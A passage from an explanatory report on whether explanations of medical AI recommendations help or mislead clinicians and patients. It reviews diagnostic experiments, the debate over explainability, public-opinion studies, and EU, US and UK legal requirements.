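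But average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm over a harmless mole equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points. Since half the photographs showed melanoma, that implies a gain of only about one point in spotting cancer. The calculation also assumes that people would react the same way to an AI that was wrong more or less often, but someone who had seen it fail four times in ten might stop following its advice.

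The extra harm from the written explanation is also less certain than it appears in the table. After adjustment for differences between participants, when the AI was wrong, the written explanation lowered performance by 4.8 points more than the bare prediction did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

Participants in the same experiment also under-relied on the AI. They scored 75.8% using their own judgement, while the AI alone scored 83.3%, so they would have done better by copying it every time. They rejected a lot of good advice and accepted some bad advice.

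#### Why wrong explanations convinced people

The written explanations rarely invented things that weren't in the photograph, and more often applied a real medical criterion to an ambiguous feature. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma. A dermatologist can judge whether this much asymmetry matters, but someone without training can see only that the mole is a little uneven.

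Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, participants shown low-quality text did 11.7 points better than those shown low-quality heat maps, so they followed the text even when it was poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people were more confident in wrong answers when a language model had explained them, and that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Generic explanations are hard to disprove because they fit many moles.

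### Do doctors resist wrong advice?

The same researchers gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Each saw 12 photographs, most of them showing one of four skin conditions, and entered up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (about 26 points) and smallest with the written explanation (about 18 points), the reverse of the result among the public.

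Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, and on average they did. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two displays runs from about 21 points worse with the text to 4 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the text made no difference.

The physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, so Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians resisted wrong advice. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because physicians who get only about one diagnosis in nine right have little accuracy to lose. If a doctor replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, their accuracy would not change, even though they had followed bad advice.

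A comparison with 320 medical students better supports the idea that experience protects people. On the same task, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 6.7 points higher among the students. People with less knowledge of skin disease were also more likely to show this pattern. A plausible reason is that experienced doctors compare the explanation with what they already know, while beginners may have little to compare it with.

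The written explanation did help physicians in one respect. Without AI, their confidence had almost no connection with whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With the written explanation, the correlation was 0.49. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this benefit, which matters because a GP who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

### Three formats for a language model's answer

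The form of a written explanation may affect whether it helps or harms. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. They randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different form: a short output with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

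| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short output | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

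The ranges in the last column depend on whether the reasons given with the wrong diagnosis were themselves correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the model's mistakes. The figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five, but not when it is compared with the short output, because radiologists in the step-by-step and short-output groups followed wrong advice about equally often. The step-by-step group did better partly because they received better advice and partly because they followed correct advice somewhat more often (91% to 94% of the time, against 81% to 90%).

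Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant. They point out that this excludes the cases in which the format made the most difference. Another analysis used all the cases and adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. A hospital choosing between the formats would get both effects, so the overall result is useful even if the cause is uncertain.

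The figures on wrong advice also come from very few cases. Of the 20 cases, GPT-4 was wrong in four with step-by-step reasoning, five with the short output and seven with the list, so a single misleading scan could change the percentages a lot.

The poor result for the list of five is surprising, since clinicians in interviews often ask for competing diagnoses. In three of the 20 cases, the list included the right answer but not in first place, so radiologists had a chance to pick it out. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, which discourages doctors from thinking of others. Another possibility is that the list justified each option too briefly to help doctors choose between them. Radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so such ratings are a poor guide to accuracy.

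### Marks on a brain scan

An annotation on a scan is a simpler explanation than a paragraph. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from 10 countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. Each participant read all 50 in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

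Ignoring correct advice did more damage than following wrong advice, and people ignored correct advice most when they were unsure. Annotations made them less likely to ignore it and improved their accuracy, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. This is good evidence that an explanation can help, but which mistake does more damage depends on the AI's accuracy. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the trial's publication in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that the advice was right in 80% of cases, so there were four times as many opportunities to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. With a less accurate system, over-reliance might have been the bigger problem.

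Yesil reports that correct AI advice with annotations raised the odds of a right answer by 84% compared with no AI (odds ratio 1.84, 95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that odds ratio, someone who got 80% of scans right alone would get about 88% right with the annotated advice. The improvement includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added. Readers were also about two seconds faster per scan than without AI, but that difference could easily be chance.

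Marks on a scan may work well because the reader can check them. An annotation shows a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can then see whether there is blood. The sentence about the uneven mole described what to look for, but members of the public couldn't judge whether what they saw was abnormal. An explanation probably helps people catch errors only when checking it is easier than solving the whole problem themselves.

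### Averages hide different reactions

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had 10 clinicians (nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician) estimate fetal age by eye from ultrasound images. The clinicians did this first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the new one, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week one they have seen before.

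The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction. It fell again to 14.3 with the explanation, but a change that small could be due to chance. The stages came in the same order, so practice may also explain some of the improvement. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so these clinicians, like the public in the skin experiment, would have done better by copying it.

The averages hide large differences between participants. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate with explanations. Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would improve. With only 10 participants, the researchers could have found only very strong predictors.

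The researchers also classified each estimate as appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on whether the model or the clinician had been closer to the truth. Moving towards a better model estimate counted as appropriate reliance, and moving towards a worse one counted as over-reliance. With explanations, 69% of estimates showed appropriate reliance, compared with 66% without, which is no clear improvement. Under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. Confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but trust in the model didn't, and participants were less comfortable with using such software in their own practice at the end of the study than at the start.

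Some experiments find that the explanation itself improves accuracy. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) was 2.8 percentage points higher with an explained system than with a standard one. They also spent longer looking at the image when they disagreed with the AI or the lesion was complex, which suggests they were working harder on those cases. The gain is modest, but it came on top of ordinary AI advice and among specialists who were already good at the task.

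### Do explanations help with treatment?

Most of these experiments involve diagnosing an image with a known answer. The invented patient's GP is instead choosing between an SGLT2 inhibitor and a GLP-1 drug. Both could be reasonable, and the better choice depends partly on what the patient wants, so an experimenter can't simply mark the answer as right or wrong.

Earlier work on treatment isn't very reassuring. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' choices worse. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a 2023 experiment on prescribing for sepsis. On average, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings didn't correlate with how closely they followed the advice. Asking doctors whether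 an explanation is useful therefore doesn't show whether it influences them. The question isn't settled, though, because Nicolson and colleagues did find a link between usefulness ratings and accuracy in their small group.

Some forms of explanation produce much more agreement than others. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants made remote decisions about throat infections. They agreed with advice from the Centor score, a short checklist of signs that doctors have used for decades, 42% of the time. They agreed with AI advice 63% of the time when it included feature contributions and 76% of the time when it included similar examples. Canadian clinicians had doubted explanations based on similar patients, so explanations that doctors are wary of in interviews may still sway them when they make decisions.

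An important use of a patient-centred explanation is to reveal that the system lacks a relevant fact about the patient, but none of these experiments tests this. A GP who sees which facts the system used may notice that the patient's thrush isn't among them. An experiment could test this by leaving a relevant fact out of the system's input, giving it to the doctor separately, and counting how many doctors change the recommendation. That would be much closer to a consultation than having doctors assess photographs when they and the AI have the same information.

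### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

Explanations may do more harm when people see them before making their own judgement. Xu and colleagues showed half of their participants the AI's suggestion first and had the other half judge alone first. Final accuracy was about the same either way. But among physicians who saw a written explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher than among those who judged alone first. The groups were small, and in the published abstract, as listed by Stanford University, the researchers write only that showing the diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer seen.

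Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary evidence that suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little when they came later. Both findings could be true, because an early suggestion can bring up a disease the doctor would not have considered but can also stop the doctor from considering others. Zewe reports that the skin researchers suggest a compromise in which the doctor makes a diagnosis first and the AI then points out other conditions worth considering. Most of the physicians Mansi and Riedl interviewed already preferred that order.

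A GP with only ten minutes may not want to type in a choice of drug before seeing the software's suggestion. It would be easier to ask for a first choice only when the decision is difficult or the software's suggestion is uncertain.

### What evaluations usually measure

Many evaluations don't test whether explanations improve decisions. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 American clinical workers, 78% of them nurses, about four ways to explain a prediction of death in intensive care. Fifteen preferred a written explanation from a language model, and 12 preferred LIME, which highlighted influential words in the patient's notes. Nobody ranked highlights based on the model's attention weights first, and 21 complained that those highlights were irrelevant, with some falling on words such as "of" and "with". Showing similar patients came last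 for use in practice, although many participants said that it increased trust.

The survey is useful for choosing a display that people won't immediately reject. But participants made no decisions about patients, and the researchers had checked that the examples contained nothing obviously wrong. The survey therefore couldn't show how written explanations affect people when the AI is wrong, which is when they did the most harm in the skin experiment.

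Smaller evaluations often measure even less. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a study of software for detecting abnormal heart rhythms, reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The developers took the agreement as strong validation, but greater trust would leave cardiologists worse off if the model was unreliable. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one hospital gave the SHAP explanations average scores between 3.6 and 4.6 out of 5, but the researchers say this isn't evidence of clinical benefit.

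Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, looked for studies that had tested explanations from real AI models on suitable users. They screened thousands of papers and found 274 about healthcare applications. Of these, 84 had no user evaluation, 39 didn't evaluate the explanation, and 18 tested it on people without the relevant knowledge. Only 82 met all the conditions.

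According to the review, most papers on evaluation concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. Performance usually means how well someone does on a set of test cases, not whether patients end up healthier. None of the experiments described above followed patients afterwards, and Spitzer and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own. Doctors can also diagnose more accurately in a quiet experiment than in a busy clinic, or become more dependent on the software after a year. Only a trial in routine care could measure these effects.

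### Has anyone tested patients' decisions?

None of these experiments tested how explaining a recommendation to patients affects their choices about their own care. The 623 people in the skin experiment judged photographs of strangers, with no symptoms, history or worry of their own. Their results are a reason for caution about chatbots that explain a diagnosis to people at home, but a patient who can ask a doctor about the explanation is safer.

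Researchers have measured understanding somewhat more often, usually by asking people how well they think they understood. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports experiments in which medical students and members of the public, who stood in for patients, compared SHAP with a simpler method that removes one factor at a time. Both groups rated the simpler method easier to understand and more trustworthy, but most of the difference seemed to come from a preference for text over charts. This supports writing explanations in sentences, but it doesn't show that people understood them correctly. The skin experiment shows that people can find a text clear and still be wrong about what it supports.

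*An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a trial in *JAMA Dermatology* in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. People given AI predictions named the right condition 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for people who searched the web. They were also more confident, but they had no better understanding of what to do next. The trial tested AI help as a whole, so it can't show what an explanation would have added, but it does show that knowing the name of a condition isn't enough to act on it.

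Explanations for patients like the invented one would need a different kind of test. Researchers could give people deciding whether to start an SGLT2 inhibitor either the recommendation alone or the recommendation with an explanation like hers. Afterwards, they could ask participants what the tablet is for, how many people in 100 it helps and what to do during an illness. They could also record whether each person's choice matched what that person had said mattered to them, and whether those who started the tablet were still taking it six months later.

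## Must an AI recommendation be explained at all?

Explanations sometimes improve decisions and sometimes make bad advice more convincing. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that a hospital could do without them if it had proof that the software works. His reason, quoted in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022), is that medicine's "knowledge of underlying causal systems is in its infancy". Doctors often learn that a treatment works before anyone understands why, as they did with general anaesthesia, aspirin and citrus fruit for scurvy. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are too unreliable to reassure anyone about a single patient, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

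Luciano Floridi and colleagues had taken the opposite view in 2018, proposing "explicability" as a fifth ethical principle for AI alongside the four already used in medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice). Supporters of this view argue that without knowing the reasons for a recommendation, patients can't properly consent to it or contest it, and doctors can't take responsibility for it.

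Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, searched six databases and analysed 34 publications that argued for or against the need for explanation. They found no consensus and no trend over time. They themselves conclude that none of the arguments so far makes explanation necessary, as long as a clinician makes the decision.

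### Two meanings of "explanation"

The two sides partly mean different things by "explanation". *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) cites the definition London uses, which comes from Aristotle and requires tracing a particular event to its causes. Few treatments can be explained this way, so London can fairly say that medicine doesn't depend on it. Rueda and colleagues are concerned with who gets scarce medical resources. Someone who is denied them needs to know how and why the algorithm produced its output to tell whether the process was fair.

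A doctor could agree with London about causes and still owe the patient reasons. For the invented patient, her heart failure and the trial results are reasons enough, without a full account of how the drug protects her heart. London's side also accepts some explanation, because clinicians can use proof of performance to judge how far to trust the system, which is one of the things they ask to have explained. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone must also be able to see why the software gave this output for this patient.

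Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, and that causal explanation matters because it improves care for future patients. But they also require semantic transparency for today's patient, meaning that the user knows exactly what the software's terms refer to. One review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models were reported to use the same international definition, yet most of their versions of it left out urine output, the part of that definition that best predicts how patients fare. Even "weight" could mean a measured weight, an estimate or an ideal weight for the patient's age and sex. A model could be 90% accurate on a definition its users wouldn't recognise, so proof of accuracy needs to come with at least an explanation of the model's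 terms.

Pierce and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, point out another weakness in the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin acts the same way every year, but many algorithms change as they receive new data, so a trial of last year's version of an algorithm is weaker evidence about this year's.

### Consent, responsibility and accuracy

Blackman and Veerapen answer the argument from consent by pointing out that doctors often work without explanations. By one estimate, up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Doctors also diagnose some illnesses by ruling out everything else, and nobody thinks this makes consent to treatment impossible.

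They then argue that a doctor who uses the software alongside other knowledge can explain the treatment from that knowledge, while a doctor with nothing else to go on couldn't judge the software's explanation anyway. This leaves out a common case, in which a doctor can check a reason but wouldn't have found it alone, as with the marks on the brain scans.

On responsibility, they compare an unexplained AI tool to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and doctors follow them or depart from them without accountability breaking down. That's a good reply to anyone who thinks a doctor must understand everything behind a recommendation. But doctors can read a guideline. The invented patient's GP can see that the rule about heart failure doesn't mention recurrent thrush, and can depart from it for that reason. If the software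 gives only a drug name, the GP can't tell whether it took the patient's infections into account.

One mathematical argument against requiring explainability is that the best algorithm people can understand can equal, but never beat, the best algorithm of any kind. Requiring explainability may therefore reduce accuracy and can't increase it. But this is true of the best possible algorithms, which are not the ones a hospital can buy. The argument also doesn't apply to SHAP or LIME, because they explain a model without changing it. And it considers only the algorithm's accuracy, although patients get the result of a doctor and an algorithm working together.

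They accept that their case is weakest where no clinician decides, and they think that fundamental rights and fairness rule out unexplained software that acts alone. That exception may grow. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, describe five levels of autonomy, from software that only provides information to software that manages care adaptively. The important boundary is between the level where a person authorises each action and the level where the software acts within set limits without that authorisation. An agent that adjusted the invented patient's diuretic overnight would be past this boundary, and her doctor could no longer explain the decision.

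### The cardiac arrest alert

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines whether AI recommendations must be explained, using the case of software in use at Copenhagen's emergency call centre. The software listens to calls and alerts the dispatcher if the patient seems to be in cardiac arrest. Every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of survival, and dispatchers recognise only about 75% of cases. On recordings of past calls, the software recognised more cases than dispatchers did, and faster.

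Proof of performance was not enough to improve results in practice. In a randomised trial, dispatchers with the software recognised no more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without it, because they rarely acted on its alerts as they should have. Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers did not trust it. The software raised many false alarms, and it showed neither its confidence nor the words that had triggered the alert.

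Some false alarms are unavoidable because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of the calls. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 callers are reporting one, and that the software catches 85 of them while wrongly flagging 3% of the other calls (both rates are invented). It would raise 85 true alerts and 297 false ones, so more than three quarters of the alerts would be wrong. A dispatcher who didn't know this would soon decide that the software was useless, but one who did might accept it, because checking an alert takes only a question or two about breathing. Dispatchers may have needed to be told that figure, rather than how the neural network works.

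After four online workshops, Amann and colleagues worked through two possible futures for the system:

- Without explanations, everything would rest on validation. The developers would have to show that the software copes with every dialect and accent in Denmark, and it should decline to predict when it doesn't understand a caller. Dispatchers would need training on the evidence. There is also a circular problem, because a trial can succeed only if dispatchers trust the software before the trial has given them a reason to.
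- With explanations, the screen could highlight the phrases behind an alert, using a method such as LIME. A dispatcher might notice a remark that had seemed unimportant earlier in the call. But the model belongs to a private company, someone would have to validate the highlights as well, and dispatchers would have seconds to read them.

They overstate the problem when they conclude that without explanations the software barely supports the decision, since the dispatcher can only obey or ignore it. The centre's own protocol tells the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, which is an independent check that doesn't require an explanation of the algorithm. Nobody has tested whether highlighted phrases would have changed the trial's result, so it's only a guess that they would have.

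Their practical conclusion is more convincing. Whether a system needs explanations depends on who uses it, how much time they have and what else they can check, so they warn against any law that would make explainability compulsory everywhere or ban certain types of algorithm. They also note that a dispatcher rarely has to justify the advice to anyone, whereas a clinician who recommends a treatment does. The alert could probably do without explanations if it were well validated, its false-alarm rate were reported honestly and the dispatcher could check it quickly. The GP's software does need explanations, because the GP has to weigh its advice against facts the software may not have and then discuss the result with the patient.

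### What the public chose

In 2021, Van der Veer and colleagues published the results of two citizens' juries in Britain, in which members of the public heard evidence and then weighed accuracy against explainability. Jurors favoured accuracy in the medical scenarios, which were stroke diagnosis and kidney transplant matching, but valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. Blackman and Veerapen cite the juries as proof that people trust accurate systems more than understandable ones, but this is right only for medicine.

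In a Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues, also from 2021, respondents chose between imaginary hospitals whose AI systems differed in several ways. They cared most that a physician kept final responsibility, and next about explainability. This seems to conflict with the juries' results, but the two are compatible if people want a good diagnosis above all and also want someone who can answer for it. The difference in method matters too, since the juries had to trade accuracy against explainability, while the survey respondents weighed several features at once.

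The more recent smartwatch experiment doesn't repeat the test of accuracy against explanation, because none of its labels gave a reason for a particular alert. The participants in all of these studies were judging imaginary systems, and someone who has just received a frightening result may want reasons more than a juror does.

### What the law requires

No general law requires clinicians to explain AI recommendations, but several rules cover parts of the problem. The main European ones are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and the AI Act, which governs AI systems according to risk.

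| Rule | Who must inform whom | What they must tell them | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation informs the person | Which personal data the software used, how, and with what consequences | Decisions that a clinician really makes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The maker informs the hospital | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, and how to interpret the output | Anything for the patient |
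| AI Act, Article 14 | The maker equips the staff who oversee the system | Its limits, the danger of over-reliance, and how to override it | The medical case for a recommendation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system informs the person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Most medical devices |
| US exemption for decision support | The maker informs the clinician | Enough about the basis to review it independently | Patients |
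| Informed consent | The clinician informs the patient | Important risks and, in many places, reasonable alternatives | How the software works |

#### European data protection law

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the main authority on explanation under the GDPR. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had scored her poorly. When she asked how she had been scored, the credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

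The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation. The agency had to describe the procedure it had actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. Neither the formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't follow them. The agency had to explain the decision even if its system was complex. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

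The Court used the regulation's non-binding introduction to interpret its binding articles. This answers critics of a right to explanation, who used to object that the phrase appeared only in the introduction. Blackman and Veerapen still reported that objection in a paper published six days after the ruling.

Few patients will benefit from this right, though, because it covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, and a clinician usually decides. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that human oversight, which exists to protect patients, can weaken their claim to an explanation. Some protection may remain, because in its earlier *SCHUFA* ruling (2023) the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender draws strongly on it. A clinic that approved every AI recommendation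 without looking might face the same argument, although that case was about credit, not medicine.

The invented patient can still ask to see her data and have errors corrected, whoever made the decision. If her record contained a mistyped eGFR, finding and correcting it would help her more than an explanation of the algorithm. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

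#### The AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act fills at most part of the gap. Its right to an explanation covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of an AI system, so a human decision can count. But the text in the European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure, and to cases where no other EU law already provides it.

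Most clinical decision support is high-risk by another route. The law firm update *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, from Taylor Wessing, explains that AI medical devices qualify through Article 6(1) and Annex I, the list of product safety laws. Article 86 therefore doesn't normally apply to them. Ankolekar says the Act gives patients a legal basis for explanations of medical recommendations, which is broader than the wording supports. The GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't apply to the invented patient because her GP makes the decision, and Article 86 probably doesn't either, since the GP's software is likely to be a medical device.

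There are exceptions. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, so the patient might have a right to an explanation if software helped to refuse her funding for a GLP-1 drug. It also includes systems that assess emergency calls or triage emergency patients, probably including the Copenhagen alert. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that, under the draft guidelines, emergency triage systems may also be medical devices. As Article 86 is worded, that overlap shouldn't remove the patient's right, but no court has ruled on it.

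Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk medical devices. Makers must design the system so that users can interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and performance for particular patient groups. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a maker could comply without offering a reason for each recommendation. Staff must be able to overrule or stop the system.

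Software doesn't have to meet these duties yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act and isn't among the provisions listed as delayed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but in practice it probably can't apply until December 2027, when the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk take effect.

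Several kinds of software may escape for longer, or altogether:

- Systems already on the market when the duties begin come under them only if their design changes significantly, according to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.
- Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), devices that a hospital builds for its own use don't count as high-risk by the medical-device route, and nor do most devices in the lowest risk class.
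- The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit duties that product safety law already covers to an equivalent standard.

#### The American test

The first question in American law is whether software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from that category if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

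*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Software that uses single test results, such as an HbA1c, can qualify, but software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor can't. A program that estimates someone's future risk of cardiovascular events can fall outside device regulation, while one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. According to a legal commentary in the *National Law Review*, the agency also considers time pressure and the degree of automation when it judges whether independent review is realistic.

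The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends meeting the review condition by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language description of how developers built and validated the algorithm. Another commentary in the *National Law Review* adds that the software should show relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown. For the invented patient, that would mean listing her heart failure and eGFR and noting that her weight is missing.

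A program that issues a directive fails the test. The FDA says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A GLP-1 drug might also suit the example patient, so a maker would be safer showing both options, as many clinicians want.

In effect, the law lets makers either allow clinicians to review the basis of the advice or accept regulation of the software as a device. Device regulation brings scrutiny of safety and effectiveness but no general duty to give reasons for each output. This resembles a compromise between London's side and Floridi's, but neither route gives patients anything directly. The exemption covers only software for professionals.

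A separate 2024 federal rule required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about predictive tools, including their training data and how they performed in testing. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing this "model card" requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation. A hospital that relies on the information should check whether the removal has taken effect, and could require the information by contract instead.

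#### Informed consent

Consent law concerns the treatment more than the software. The leading British case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), involved a woman with diabetes whose doctor hadn't warned her that her baby's shoulders might become stuck during birth. The Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose material risks and discuss reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. American states are divided between a similar standard and one based on what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

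A GP who follows *Montgomery* has to tell the invented patient about genital infections, because her four episodes of thrush make that risk plainly material to her. The GP doesn't have to explain how the drug works in the kidney or how the software ranked it. This supports Blackman and Veerapen's view that consent has never depended on mechanisms. If the software shows only its own reasoning, the GP has to supply everything the law requires.

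*Montgomery* doesn't settle whether a doctor must say that AI was involved. A court could find AI's involvement material if the tool had never been tested on people like the patient, or if she had said she would object. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) argue for disclosure because it recognises the dignity of the people affected. They also draw on the history of informed consent to argue that an explanation can be selective, and that professional norms, as well as written rules, can enforce it.

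#### A regulator's worked example

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the most detailed official example of an explanation for patients. Its *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis* describes a hospital whose neural network finds tumours on scans. The hospital chooses from six types of explanation, the same six that version 2 of the Explanation Ontology added.

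It prioritises four explanations for the patient: the reasons for the result, how it affects her and what happens next, who is responsible and can answer questions, and how safe and accurate the system is. A clinician explains these face to face and provides a printed or emailed copy. Details of the data and of efforts to prevent bias go in a second layer, on paper or in an app. The doctors show the patient her scan with the suspicious area highlighted, and say how confident they are after weighing the AI's result against the other evidence. Staff also have to learn how to interpret the system's uncertainty and plan how to describe its role in their judgement.

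This comes closer to what patients ask for than any of the statutes, but it has weak points. The example treats the highlighted scan as an intuitive way to show what the system found, but the pathology comparison suggested that the heat maps experts like best aren't always the most faithful. The example also covers only the diagnosis, not the choice of treatment, the alternatives or what the patient hopes to avoid. A hospital that copied it exactly for the invented patient could explain the software well and still never ask her about the thrush.
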